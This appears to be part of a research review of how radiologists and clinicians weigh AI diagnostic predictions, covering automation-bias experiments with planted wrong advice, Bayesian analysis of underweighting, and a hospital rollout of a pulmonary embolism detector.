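Assisted readers sometimes do better than the AI alone. In Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors looked for pneumothorax on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, a position that makes it harder to see. The reference standard was a CT scan taken within six hours. The AI had a sensitivity of 61.0% and a specificity of 94.3%. With its help, the three specialists among them reached 68.0% and 95.6%.

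Without help, the specialists were already more sensitive than the AI, at 65.6%, and their gain from using it was in specificity, which rose from 90.9%. They may also have recognised some of the AI's mistakes, because 10 of its 19 false alarms were skin folds. The three residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%, still below the AI's. These comparisons with the AI are approximate because each doctor read a different selection of X-rays, with a higher proportion of pneumothorax cases than the full set used to score the AI.

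Readers can also beat an AI that raises many false alarms. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* describes an AI that found 94.1% of strokes on difficult brain scans but had a specificity of only 50.0%. With its help, five readers raised their sensitivity from 74.6% to 90.6%, while their specificity fell only from 88.8% to 84.0%. They gained most of the AI's ability to find strokes without accepting most of its false alarms, so they must have been able to judge which warnings were right. The specificity figures are based on just 80 readings of scans without a stroke.

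*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study from ordinary hospital work with a similar result. Among patients with suspected fractures, radiologists using AI were right 97.6% of the time, compared with 92 to 93% for two AI products alone. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools many studies and finds that assisted readers did about as well as AI alone, with a sensitivity of 88% against 89% and a specificity of 93% against 92%. However, the figures for assisted readers come from only three studies, which were not the same set that tested the AI alone.

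### Why the share of the gap is not the weight on the AI

The 26% share in the tuberculosis study only coincidentally resembles the weight b of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for their radiologists. The weight describes how far a reader moves in response to the AI's evidence, whereas the share describes how much the reader's answers improve, which also depends on what the reader already knew.

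A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a reader has an AUROC of 0.80 and the AI 0.90, and that the evidence from each follows a normal distribution with the same spread in healthy and diseased patients. The reader gives full weight to their own reading and a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence, and ignores any overlap. The result depends on how strongly the reader's errors correlate with the AI's:

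| Correlation between errors | Assisted AUROC | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.895 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.843 | 43% |

The weight is 0.26 in every row. If the errors are unrelated, even this low weight nearly closes the gap, and full weight would raise the AUROC to 0.937, closing 137% of the gap, so a reader could do better than the AI alone. A reader who ignores the film and copies the AI closes exactly 100% of the gap while contributing nothing of their own.

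Readers could always have copied the AI, so a share below 100% shows that they could have scored better on that measure. It doesn't show whether they gave the AI too little weight, counted shared evidence twice, or followed it on the wrong cases. Only a comparison with the Bayesian benchmark could distinguish these errors, and none of the studies provides one. In the tuberculosis study, no physician even read the same patient both with and without the AI, and in the bowel study the radiologists gave only yes-or-no answers.

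A single weight may not accurately describe how readers use the AI's results. A reader who uses the AI only to rule out disease gives its negative results a lot of weight and its positive results none. Averaging the two weights would wrongly suggest that the reader slightly underweights all results.

### How cases and reference standards affect the gap

The size of the gap between AI alone and assisted readers depends on how researchers choose the cases. Many reader studies use enriched case sets, which contain far more disease than a clinic would see, so that readers don't have to work through thousands of normal images. In the Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, half of the 500 women had cancer, and the researchers did not tell the 17 radiologists. A screening trial that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues review detected cancer in about 5 or 6 of every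 1,000 women.

Radiologists who are used to cancer being rare need strong evidence before calling a mammogram suspicious. Without AI, the Singapore radiologists had specificities of about 95 to 97% but found only 55 to 69% of the cancers. Their caution suits a screening clinic but lowers their accuracy in a test where half the women have cancer. The AI's cutoff came from a formula that weights sensitivity and specificity equally. On AUROC, which does not depend on a cutoff, the AI scored 0.93, while junior residents improved from 0.84 to 0.86 with its help and senior residents from 0.85 to 0.88. Neither gain was statistically significant.

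Jin and colleagues used a random sample of outpatients, which avoids enrichment. This sample produced the smallest gap among the six studies in the table, at 0.04. More than half of its abnormalities were kinds the AI was not designed to detect, so the physicians had more to contribute. Three assisted radiologists scored above the AI's 0.901, although two of them had scored about the same as the AI without assistance.

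Some reference standards may also favour the AI. Ajmera and colleagues used the majority opinion of three other radiologists, which may favour their AI because it had learned what radiologists usually report from 1.5 million X-rays that radiologists had labelled. Laboratory tests, biopsies and CT scans avoid this problem, and the AI still outperformed assisted readers in the tuberculosis and prostate studies, which used laboratory tests and biopsies. In both studies, however, the researchers tested the AI largely on patients from hospitals that had also supplied its training data. Some of the researchers in Ajmera and colleagues' study also worked for the company that makes the AI.

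With other cases and other products, AI may not outperform radiologists. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* compared AI with 204 radiologists on chest X-rays. The radiologists reached an AUROC of 0.97 and the AI 0.92, a difference that was not statistically significant. The readings date from late 2020, and the AI's score combines four commercial products. The radiologists' score is based on their median answer for each X-ray, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's answer because individual mistakes cancel out. The study therefore shows that a group of radiologists could do at least as well as those products, but not how one radiologist would compare with them or how much that radiologist would gain from seeing their output.

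## Experiments in which readers followed wrong AI advice

In several experiments, researchers gave readers wrong AI results, and many readers accepted them and became much less accurate. This is automation bias in the looser medical sense, but it doesn't show that the readers gave the AI more weight than its evidence deserved, because a reader who uses a generally reliable AI correctly will also be misled by some of its mistakes.

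### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

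| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

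The table compares ratings of different mammograms. No radiologist read without AI suggestions, so they might have given some of the wrong ratings anyway. A wrong rating also may not match the suggestion, because the scale has several categories. Still, the 60-percentage-point gap among inexperienced radiologists is probably too large to come only from harder cases.

### Wrong results on X-rays for lung cancer

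In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and 12 of the labels were wrong. The analysis covers five radiologists and excludes a sixth who did not fully believe the cover story.

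The AI labelled four cancers normal. The radiologists missed these cancers in 2.7% of readings without the AI and in 21 to 33% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the label. For the eight healthy patients whom the AI labelled abnormal, the radiologists recommended unnecessary follow-up in 51.4% of readings without the AI and in 80.5 to 86.0% with it. On the 78 X-rays that the AI labelled correctly, the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

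The wrong labels clearly changed decisions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each session produced only 20 readings of the four cancers and 40 of the eight healthy patients, and the confidence interval for unnecessary follow-up without AI runs from 19% to 82%. The setting may also have encouraged the radiologists to agree with the AI, because an experimenter read each AI result aloud over a video call and the radiologists answered aloud.

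### The same advice labelled as human or AI

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested whether physicians respond differently to advice when they think it comes from an AI. 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays, which came with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. In both cases, the instructions said the source performed on par with experts. For each participant, two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

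Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The lack of a detectable effect makes a general aversion to machines a less likely explanation for underweighting.

Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses, 28% accepted both, and 44% accepted one. They accepted about half of the wrong advice, while the other physicians accepted about 62%. Participants who disagreed with a diagnosis had to supply an alternative, which may have raised these figures. Gaube and colleagues did not ask anyone to diagnose the cases without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors the advice caused.

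### Newer experiments with AI scores

The wrong advice in these three experiments was a category or a diagnosis, whereas the 227 radiologists in the main experiment saw probabilities. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A score can show readers when the AI is unsure, but in two newer experiments, readers still made more mistakes when scores were wrong.

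In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw all of an AI's scores, from 0 to 100, for three possible causes. On conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without the scores and 50% with them.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment at the University of Nottingham with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without the AI and again six weeks later with it. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

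However, the readers improved when the AI raised false alarms. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had marked. For one of these women, the AI's highest score was 35%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall her for further tests fell from six to two. The researchers counted the marks as false positives, but a reader who already suspected cancer could reasonably find a score of 35% reassuring. Readers may also have recalled fewer women in the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI, which would help explain both results.

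### Why a wrong answer does not prove overweighting

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a widely used classification in which over-reliance means changing a correct initial decision after receiving wrong AI advice. This definition depends on the advice being wrong, which the person did not know at the time. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions.

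Suppose a reader puts the probability of a finding at 30%, and the AI returns a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 6. The reader's odds should rise from 0.43 to 2.57, a probability of 72%. If the researchers planted that result in the case of a patient without the finding, a reader who used the AI correctly will wrongly think the finding is probably present. The table shows the reader's final probability at different weights on the AI's result, including the 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

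| Weight on the AI | Probability after the result | Reports the finding above 50% | Orders follow-up above one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 41% | No | Yes |
| 1 (correct) | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 86% | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 50%, the underweighting reader avoids the mistake, while the other two make it. At a threshold of one third, all three change from a correct decision to a wrong one. Even a reader who gave the AI far too little weight may therefore be misled, so a yes-or-no answer can't show whether the reader gave it too much.

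Out of 100 patients with the same initial probability and the same genuine AI result, 72 would have the finding and 28 would not. A reader who reported it in all 100 would be right 72 times, and one who refused to change their mind would be right 28 times. If researchers examined only the 28 patients without the finding, the better policy of reporting it would appear to fail every time.

Radiologists can underweight AI predictions and still be misled by wrong ones. Both happened in the main experiment, where Yu and colleagues found that the AI's largest errors made the radiologists less accurate.

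### What readers knew about the AI's mistakes

How far a reader should move toward the AI's suggestion also depends on how accurate they have reason to think the AI is. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first 10 suggestions were all correct. A reader who initially considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely should then have put the chance that the next suggestion was correct at 11/12, or 92%. In the main part of the test, only 70% were correct. Readers who trusted the suggestions too much may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from misleading training cases.

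Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI's AUROC was above 0.85 (it was 0.87), but this did not reveal where the mistakes were. The researchers had tried to place the wrong labels on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly. A radiologist who knew this would have had good reason to distrust a label that contradicted a confident reading.

The Nottingham researchers used real AI output, but their test set contained an unusually high proportion of the AI's mistakes. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers and marked 14 of 20 healthy women. It therefore left a slightly higher share of cancers (35%) than of healthy women (30%) unmarked, so the absence of a mark should not have reassured anyone. In ordinary screening, where the same product presumably performs much better, the absence of a mark could justify some reassurance.

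Whether those readers overweighted the AI therefore depends on the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues calculated theirs from how often findings were present in the experiment's cases. By that standard, readers in the Nottingham test erred when they became less suspicious of an unmarked mammogram. But they could have made the same error by correctly applying what they knew about the AI's usual performance. The main experiment largely avoids this problem because its researchers did not select cases for the AI's mistakes, although its participants may still have misunderstood what the AI's probabilities meant.

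### An approximate benchmark for the lung cancer experiment

None of the experiments with wrong advice measured the Bayesian benchmark, but the design of the lung cancer experiment allows a rough calculation. The simulated AI correctly labelled 41 of 45 patients with cancer and 37 of 45 without it. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 5.1 for an "abnormal" label (41/45 divided by 8/45) and about 0.11 for a "normal" label (4/45 divided by 37/45).

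Suppose a radiologist orders a CT scan when the probability of cancer exceeds one third and treats the AI's label as independent of their own reading. The table shows the initial probabilities at which the label would change the decision.

| AI label and change in decision | Full weight | Weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| "Abnormal", so the radiologist adds a scan | 9 to 33% | 25 to 33% |
| "Normal", so the radiologist cancels a scan | 33 to 82% | 33 to 47% |

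For the eight healthy patients with an "abnormal" label, the radiologists correctly decided against a scan in 48.6% of their unassisted readings, but in only 14.0 to 19.5% of readings with the label. The label thus reversed about 60 to 70% of the correct decisions. If radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26, most of the correct unassisted decisions must have come from initial probabilities between 25 and 33%. At full weight, the range is three times as wide. A different threshold for ordering a scan would move both ranges, but the range for a weight of 0.26 would still be narrower.

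This suggests that the radiologists gave the "abnormal" labels more than a quarter of their due weight, but it doesn't show that they gave them too much. The calculation is rough because the radiologists did not report probabilities and the unassisted figure is very uncertain.

The four cancers are less informative. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight should have canceled the scan after a "normal" label unless their own estimate of the probability of cancer was above 82%. The radiologists still ordered scans in 67 to 79% of these readings. They may have been very sure of those cancers, or they may have given the AI less than full weight.

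### Opinions and decisions

The main experiment asked readers for probabilities as well as decisions, so it could detect small changes of opinion. In the experiments on wrong advice, a small change often had no visible effect, while any change that crossed the decision threshold counted as complete acceptance of the AI's answer. Readers can also follow the AI in their decisions but not in their descriptions of the image.

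*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which breast imaging residents saw misleading AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. They chose a wrong category but the correct management in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers interpret this as trainees giving up their independence in management decisions. But a resident could also reasonably change the management plan, while describing the image the same way, because the new risk estimate seemed credible.

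### Less experienced and expert readers

Inexperienced readers often follow wrong advice more than experts do. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

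This difference could arise even if inexperienced readers gave the AI no more weight than experts did. If a novice and an expert both give full weight to a false alarm with a likelihood ratio of 6, the novice's estimated probability of an aneurysm might rise from 40% to 80%, leading the novice to report one, while the expert's rises from 5% to only 24%. In the brain scan experiment, the groups rated similar numbers of scans as unremarkable without AI, but the inexperienced readers may have been less certain of those ratings.

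Experts are sometimes at least as vulnerable to wrong advice as novices. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an earlier study of computer-aided detection, a forerunner of current AI tools. The software raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 0.016 but lowered that of the six most discriminating readers by 0.145. In the main experiment, experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from the AI. Novices could follow more wrong advice than experts and still benefit as much, because they may also follow more correct advice.

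### Where the results still conflict

The behaviour of the inexperienced mammogram readers conflicts most strongly with the main experiment. Suppose there are five possible categories, a reader expects the AI to be right 92% of the time, and all wrong categories are equally likely. The AI's suggestion then multiplies the odds of the suggested category over the reader's own choice by 44. A reader who gives the suggestion full weight should switch unless they considered their own choice more than 44 times as probable. If they give it a weight of 0.26, the multiplier is only 2.7, so they should switch only if they were close to undecided before seeing the suggestion.

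Even a reader who knew that 30% of the suggestions were wrong should have switched unless their own choice was more than nine times as probable as the suggested one. The inexperienced readers could therefore have used the suggestions correctly and still had low accuracy. Their low accuracy is hard to explain with a weight of 0.26 unless they were very unsure of most mammograms or would have misread many of them anyway. Given this and the lung cancer results, 0.26 probably does not apply to all readers and all kinds of AI advice. Readers may give AI advice more weight when the categories are clear-cut, when the AI never fails during training, or when the task requires a choice.

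The Nottingham experiment suggests that an AI result can change how carefully someone examines an image. On the cancers that the AI missed, eye tracking showed that readers fixated on points in the image slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), though these differences are small. But the equation that Agarwal and colleagues used assumes that the reader's own evidence is the same with and without the AI, apart from random noise. If a reader overlooks a cancer because the AI did not mark it, the problem is partly that they gathered less evidence of their own, which a weight on the AI's prediction cannot properly describe.

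## Whether radiologists learn to use the AI over time

"Slow updating" can mean moving too little toward the AI's prediction on a single film, which is the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues measured, or taking too long to learn, over many films, how accurate the AI is. A radiologist who starts out believing that the AI is barely better than guessing should move very little on the first film, and should move more as evidence of its accuracy accumulates. But a radiologist may also know exactly how accurate the AI is after a year of use and still give its predictions a quarter of the weight they should get. If underweighting comes from inexperience, it should fade with use, and short experiments would exaggerate the problem.

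### Four sessions without feedback

In the washout design of the main experiment, radiologists saw the AI's prediction for 30 readings in each of four sessions, so each radiologist had made 90 such readings before the last session. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of seeing the prediction separately for each session. The table shows these effects alongside those from the no-repeat design, which had a single session. The "gap" is the average difference between the radiologist's probability and the AI's.

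| | Effect of AI on the gap (percentage points) | Effect of AI on error | Time per unassisted reading, relative to the no-repeat design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-repeat design | −4.0 | +0.002 | – |
| Session 1 | −3.9 | +0.009 | +47 seconds |
| Session 2 | −3.3 | −0.002 | +3 seconds |
| Session 3 | −3.8 | +0.005 | −19 seconds |
| Session 4 | −3.0 | +0.007 | −33 seconds |

The radiologists moved toward the AI's predictions about as far in the first session as in the last, and the AI did not make them more accurate in either. Joint tests found no significant differences between sessions and designs in the AI's effect on the gap between the radiologists and the AI (p = 0.61) or on the radiologists' error (p = 0.92). The study would probably have detected a large improvement. The AI's effect on error in session 4 differed from its effect in the no-repeat design by +0.005, with a standard error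 of 0.011, so an improvement of more than about 0.017 is unlikely. Combining the evidence correctly would have reduced the error by about 0.08.

The radiologists took about 80 seconds less for an unassisted reading in the fourth session than in the first, probably because they had got used to the interface and were seeing the same 60 films again.

The radiologists were unlikely to learn more about the AI, because nobody told them which findings were really present. They could only compare the AI's predictions with their own readings, and agreement alone is a poor guide to which is more accurate. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of films and the AI on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of films, because both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. They will agree just as often if the two accuracies are swapped. In either case, a radiologist who trusts their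 own readings will attribute most of the disagreements to mistakes by the AI.

### A hospital system that introduced AI

Hospital radiologists use an AI for years and sometimes find out what was wrong with the patient, so they have more opportunity to learn than radiologists in experiments. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an academic health system that introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Their records cover 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists, including scans from before the AI was introduced. The comparisons between radiologists and the AI use 53,880 scans and 169 radiologists.

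The AI gives a yes-or-no answer. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious region. Most radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the AI served more as a second opinion than as a way to prioritize scans. The researchers used a language-processing program to extract the radiologists' diagnoses from their written reports.

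In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. This fell to 12 or 13% by the second year and then roughly stabilised. Throughout, when the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2 to 3% of scans.

Averaged over all years, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But the same asymmetry can arise even if radiologists ignore the AI. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and the AI detects 85% of the clots and wrongly flags 2% of the other patients. A radiologist who never looked at the AI and was always right would agree with 83% of its positive findings and 98% of its negative ones.

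The study is observational and has no Bayesian benchmark. The radiologists did not give probabilities or read the same scan with and without the AI, and no expert panel established which patients had a clot. If 30% of the flags were false alarms, the first-year rejection rate of 30% was right and the later rate of 12% was too low. If only 12% were false alarms, the first-year rate was too high.

The staggered rollout could help identify some effects of the AI. The three largest sites introduced it in August and September 2019, and the other five between July 2020 and July 2022. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to compare sites that already had the AI with sites that did not yet have it. This comparison cannot explain why rejections fell, because sites without the AI have no flags to reject.

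### Learning or deference

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they saw that the AI was often right. They may also have stopped checking it carefully, or feared liability for overruling a correct warning. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and radiologists at first reject all 15 along with 15 correct flags. If they learn, they may later reject only the 15 false alarms. If they just defer more often, they may reject 7 false alarms and 8 correct flags. The rejection rate falls from 30% to 15% in both cases, but only the radiologists who learned have become more accurate. Experts could distinguish learning from deference by re-reading a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's answer.

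Radiologists also had few chances to learn from these scans. In the AI period, they signed an average of 10.4 scans a month, and the AI flagged about one of them. At the first-year rejection rate, a radiologist would overrule a flag about once every three months, and would often not learn whether the AI had been right. Radiologists may have had other experience with the product, since the vendor recorded an average of about 700 notifications per radiologist, far more than the flagged scans in the sample.

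The quarter of radiologists who read the most scans, a median of 982 each, rejected 16.3% of flags, about the same as the 16.6% rejected by the next quarter, who read about 255 scans each. This is evidence against radiologists slowly learning from their own cases to reject fewer flags, although they could have learned quickly at the start or from colleagues.

### Changes in the software, the radiologists and the cases

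A better AI would also lower the rejection rate, even if radiologists didn't change how they used it. Suppose it flags 100 scans and radiologists confirm 70, for a rejection rate of 30%. If an update removes 20 of the 30 rejected flags, radiologists confirm 70 of 80, and the rate falls to 12.5%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the vendor improved the interface during the study, including its integration with the queue and the image viewer, but that the core functionality remained consistent. They do not break down the AI's false alarms by year.

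The overall diagnosis rate gives some support to this explanation. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so if radiologists had simply accepted 18 percentage points more of the same flags, the share of all scans in which they diagnosed clots would have risen by about 1.9 points. That share was 10.11% before the AI and 10.25% with it, a difference of 0.14 points with a standard error of 0.18. Including the first year, when radiologists still rejected many flags, would make the expected increase smaller, but probably not that small. However, a change in patients could have hidden an increase, and monthly rates varied between 7 and 14%.

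The group of radiologists changed too. Of the 187 who signed scans in the AI period, 80 do not appear in the earlier data. The average rejection rate can fall because sceptical radiologists leave or less sceptical ones arrive. The mix of sites also changed. The researchers count years from the first rollout in 2019, so sites that introduced the AI later entered the average only after the first year, and they may have had lower rejection rates from the start. To rule out both explanations, researchers would have to follow the same radiologists at the same sites.

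A shift toward emergency patients is a less likely explanation for the fall in rejections. Emergency scans rose from 56% of the total before the AI to 75% with it. But radiologists rejected 15.9% of flags on emergency scans and 17.2% on others, a difference far too small to account for the fall. Rejections also fell by a similar amount among emergency scans alone. Other changes in the patients could still explain the fall, especially since the first year included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

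### Which radiologists overruled the AI

Radiologists varied widely around the average. In the first year, the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of the AI's positive findings. This fell to 30% by year two and rose again to about 50% by year five. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the most sceptical radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to more independent judgement.

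Small numbers probably exaggerate these differences. Half of the 169 radiologists read only 1,920 scans between them. At the average rate, those scans would include about 205 flags, or two or three per radiologist. A radiologist with two flags in a year can only have a rejection rate of 0, 50 or 100%, so some of the rebound at the top may be chance.

Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0% (p = 0.037). Years since medical school made no significant difference. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's preview image. Those in the third quarter, who did so for 26% of alerts, rejected only 9% of flags. Those who did so least (8% of alerts) and most (45%) both rejected about 19%. The researchers suggest that those who did so least bypassed the AI, while those who did so most scrutinised it. But the causation could run the other way, since a radiologist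 who doubts a flag has more reason to look at what triggered it.

### Whether follow-up scans show who was right

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The radiologist and the AI had disagreed on very few of these 1,375. The published percentages and test statistics correspond to 26 patients whom only the AI had flagged and 48 in whom only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot.

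| Result of the second scan | Only the AI had found a clot (26 patients) | Only the radiologist had found a clot (48 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a clot | 8 | 7 |
| Only the radiologist finds one | 1 | 15 |
| Only the AI finds one | 0 | 0 |
| Neither finds one | 17 | 26 |

The repeat scans suggest that the radiologists were right to reject most of the AI's flags and wrong in many of the diagnoses they made against its advice, but these scans are an imperfect check on the first diagnosis. A second scan shows the patient's condition on a later day, when a clot may have dissolved with treatment or a new one may have formed. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. Doctors also chose which patients to scan again, probably because many still had symptoms, so these patients do not represent all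 disagreements.

Death rates cannot settle the question either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days of the first scan rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI to 5.1% with it. The standard error of the difference is 0.15 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger share of emergency patients and the pandemic could both have contributed, and no evidence links the increase to the AI.

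### 160 recommendations without feedback

The age-guessing experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* avoids the changes in people, cases and software that complicate the hospital data. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", which here means the unknown way the AI arrives at its recommendations. Each participant judged 160 photographs in random order and saw the same AI's verdict of "over 21" or "under 21" for each one. As in the X-ray experiment, they did not find out the right answer after each case.

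The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its verdict and 66% afterwards. Neither their accuracy nor the way they revised their answers changed clearly over the 160 rounds. In a fitted version of Grether's equation, the weight was 0.51 on the AI's evidence and 0.78 on the participant's own opinion. These participants therefore also underweighted the AI relative to themselves, though by less than the radiologists did.

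Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy at the end show that they had learned little. The AI was right in 80% of its "under 21" verdicts and 73% of its "over 21" verdicts. Participants who had received no information about its accuracy estimated 58% and 65%, while those who had received accuracy figures estimated 62% and 71%. Both groups wrongly thought the "over 21" verdicts were more reliable.

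People may also judge the AI by its apparent mistakes. In 3,122 cases, the AI contradicted a participant's confident opinion and the participant barely changed their answer. On the next photograph, participants revised their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other cases. Most of this difference arose because people who rarely revise their answers produce more such cases. After the researchers adjusted for this, the chance of a revision was only 0.7 percentage points lower (p = 0.18).

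The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much it might help to learn the AI's overall accuracy. In the inertial model that fitted individuals best, the weight on the AI is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the least extreme probability they consider compatible with the AI's verdict, as a share of the full distance. The average weight was 0.34. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 percentage points higher gave it about 0.03 more weight, while those who were more confident in their first answers gave it less. If believing the AI is more accurate causes people to give it more weight, correcting a 10-point error about its accuracy would change the average weight by only about 10%, though radiologists may respond differently.

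### An experiment with feedback on every case

Agarwal and colleagues call for research on training and longer experience, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes experiments with feedback on the right answer, the AI's accuracy, or both the AI's and the participant's performance. In the tuberculosis experiment by Rajpurkar and colleagues, physicians saw the true diagnosis after each practice case and still closed only about a quarter of the gap to the AI. But the researchers did not measure how the physicians used the AI before the practice, so it is unclear how much the feedback helped, if at all.

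The missing experiment would measure radiologists' weights before and after such training. Radiologists would first read a set of films with and without the AI, so that researchers could estimate b and d. They would then practise on other patients, reporting a probability for each one, seeing the AI's prediction, revising their answer and learning whether the finding was present. Finally, they would read a new set of films with and without the AI. Where possible, the feedback should come from CT scans or laboratory tests, because feedback from an expert panel would also teach radiologists to imitate the panel.

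The results could help separate several explanations for underweighting. If radiologists had underrated the AI, b should rise. If they had taken inflated probabilities literally, they should stop raising their own estimates after middling predictions. If they discount any opinion other than their own, b may stay low even when they can state the AI's accuracy correctly. Researchers would also need to test whether the radiologists had learned to allow for the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading.

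The training would have to be long. If the AI gives a probability of 40% to findings that are present in 19% of cases, a radiologist would need feedback on about 20 such predictions to notice the discrepancy with reasonable confidence. They would need feedback on about 20 for each type of film to learn how the frequency differs between films that look clear, doubtful and suspicious to them.

In the main experiment, paired readings from 68 radiologists gave an estimate of b with a standard error of 0.02. With that many readings both before and after training, researchers could reliably detect a rise in b from 0.26 to about 0.34. A control group would have to practise on the same films without feedback, because familiarity with the task might also change how radiologists use the AI.

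## Experiments that changed how the prediction is shown

Changing what radiologists see on the screen would be easier than feedback training, which would take many hours of their time. Researchers have tried delaying the AI's prediction, adding an explanation, hiding predictions that may mislead, and stating how reliable each prediction is. Their experiments mostly measured how often readers agreed with the AI or gave the right answer, and neither measure shows whether readers came closer to the Bayesian benchmark.

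### Seeing the AI's result before or after a first reading

A reader who combines the evidence correctly should reach the same answer whatever order it comes in, because log-odds add up to the same total in any order. If readers' answers depend on when they see the AI's result, then they combine the evidence badly in at least one order, or the order changes what they notice on the film.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested two times for showing the AI's result to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the result together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading first, then saw the result and could revise their answers. The AI gave each finding a score, and a red triangle flagged scores of 60% or more. A finding counted as present if at least half of a separate group of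 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

Radiologists who saw the AI's result from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who committed to a reading first. After seeing the result, the second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. They added 47 findings that the AI had flagged and removed 18 that it had not, which is about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. Without the 47 additions, they would have reported about 61% of the flagged findings. If the two groups would have read alike without AI, the flags raised this share by about 10 percentage points when shown from the start and by about 4 when shown after the first reading.

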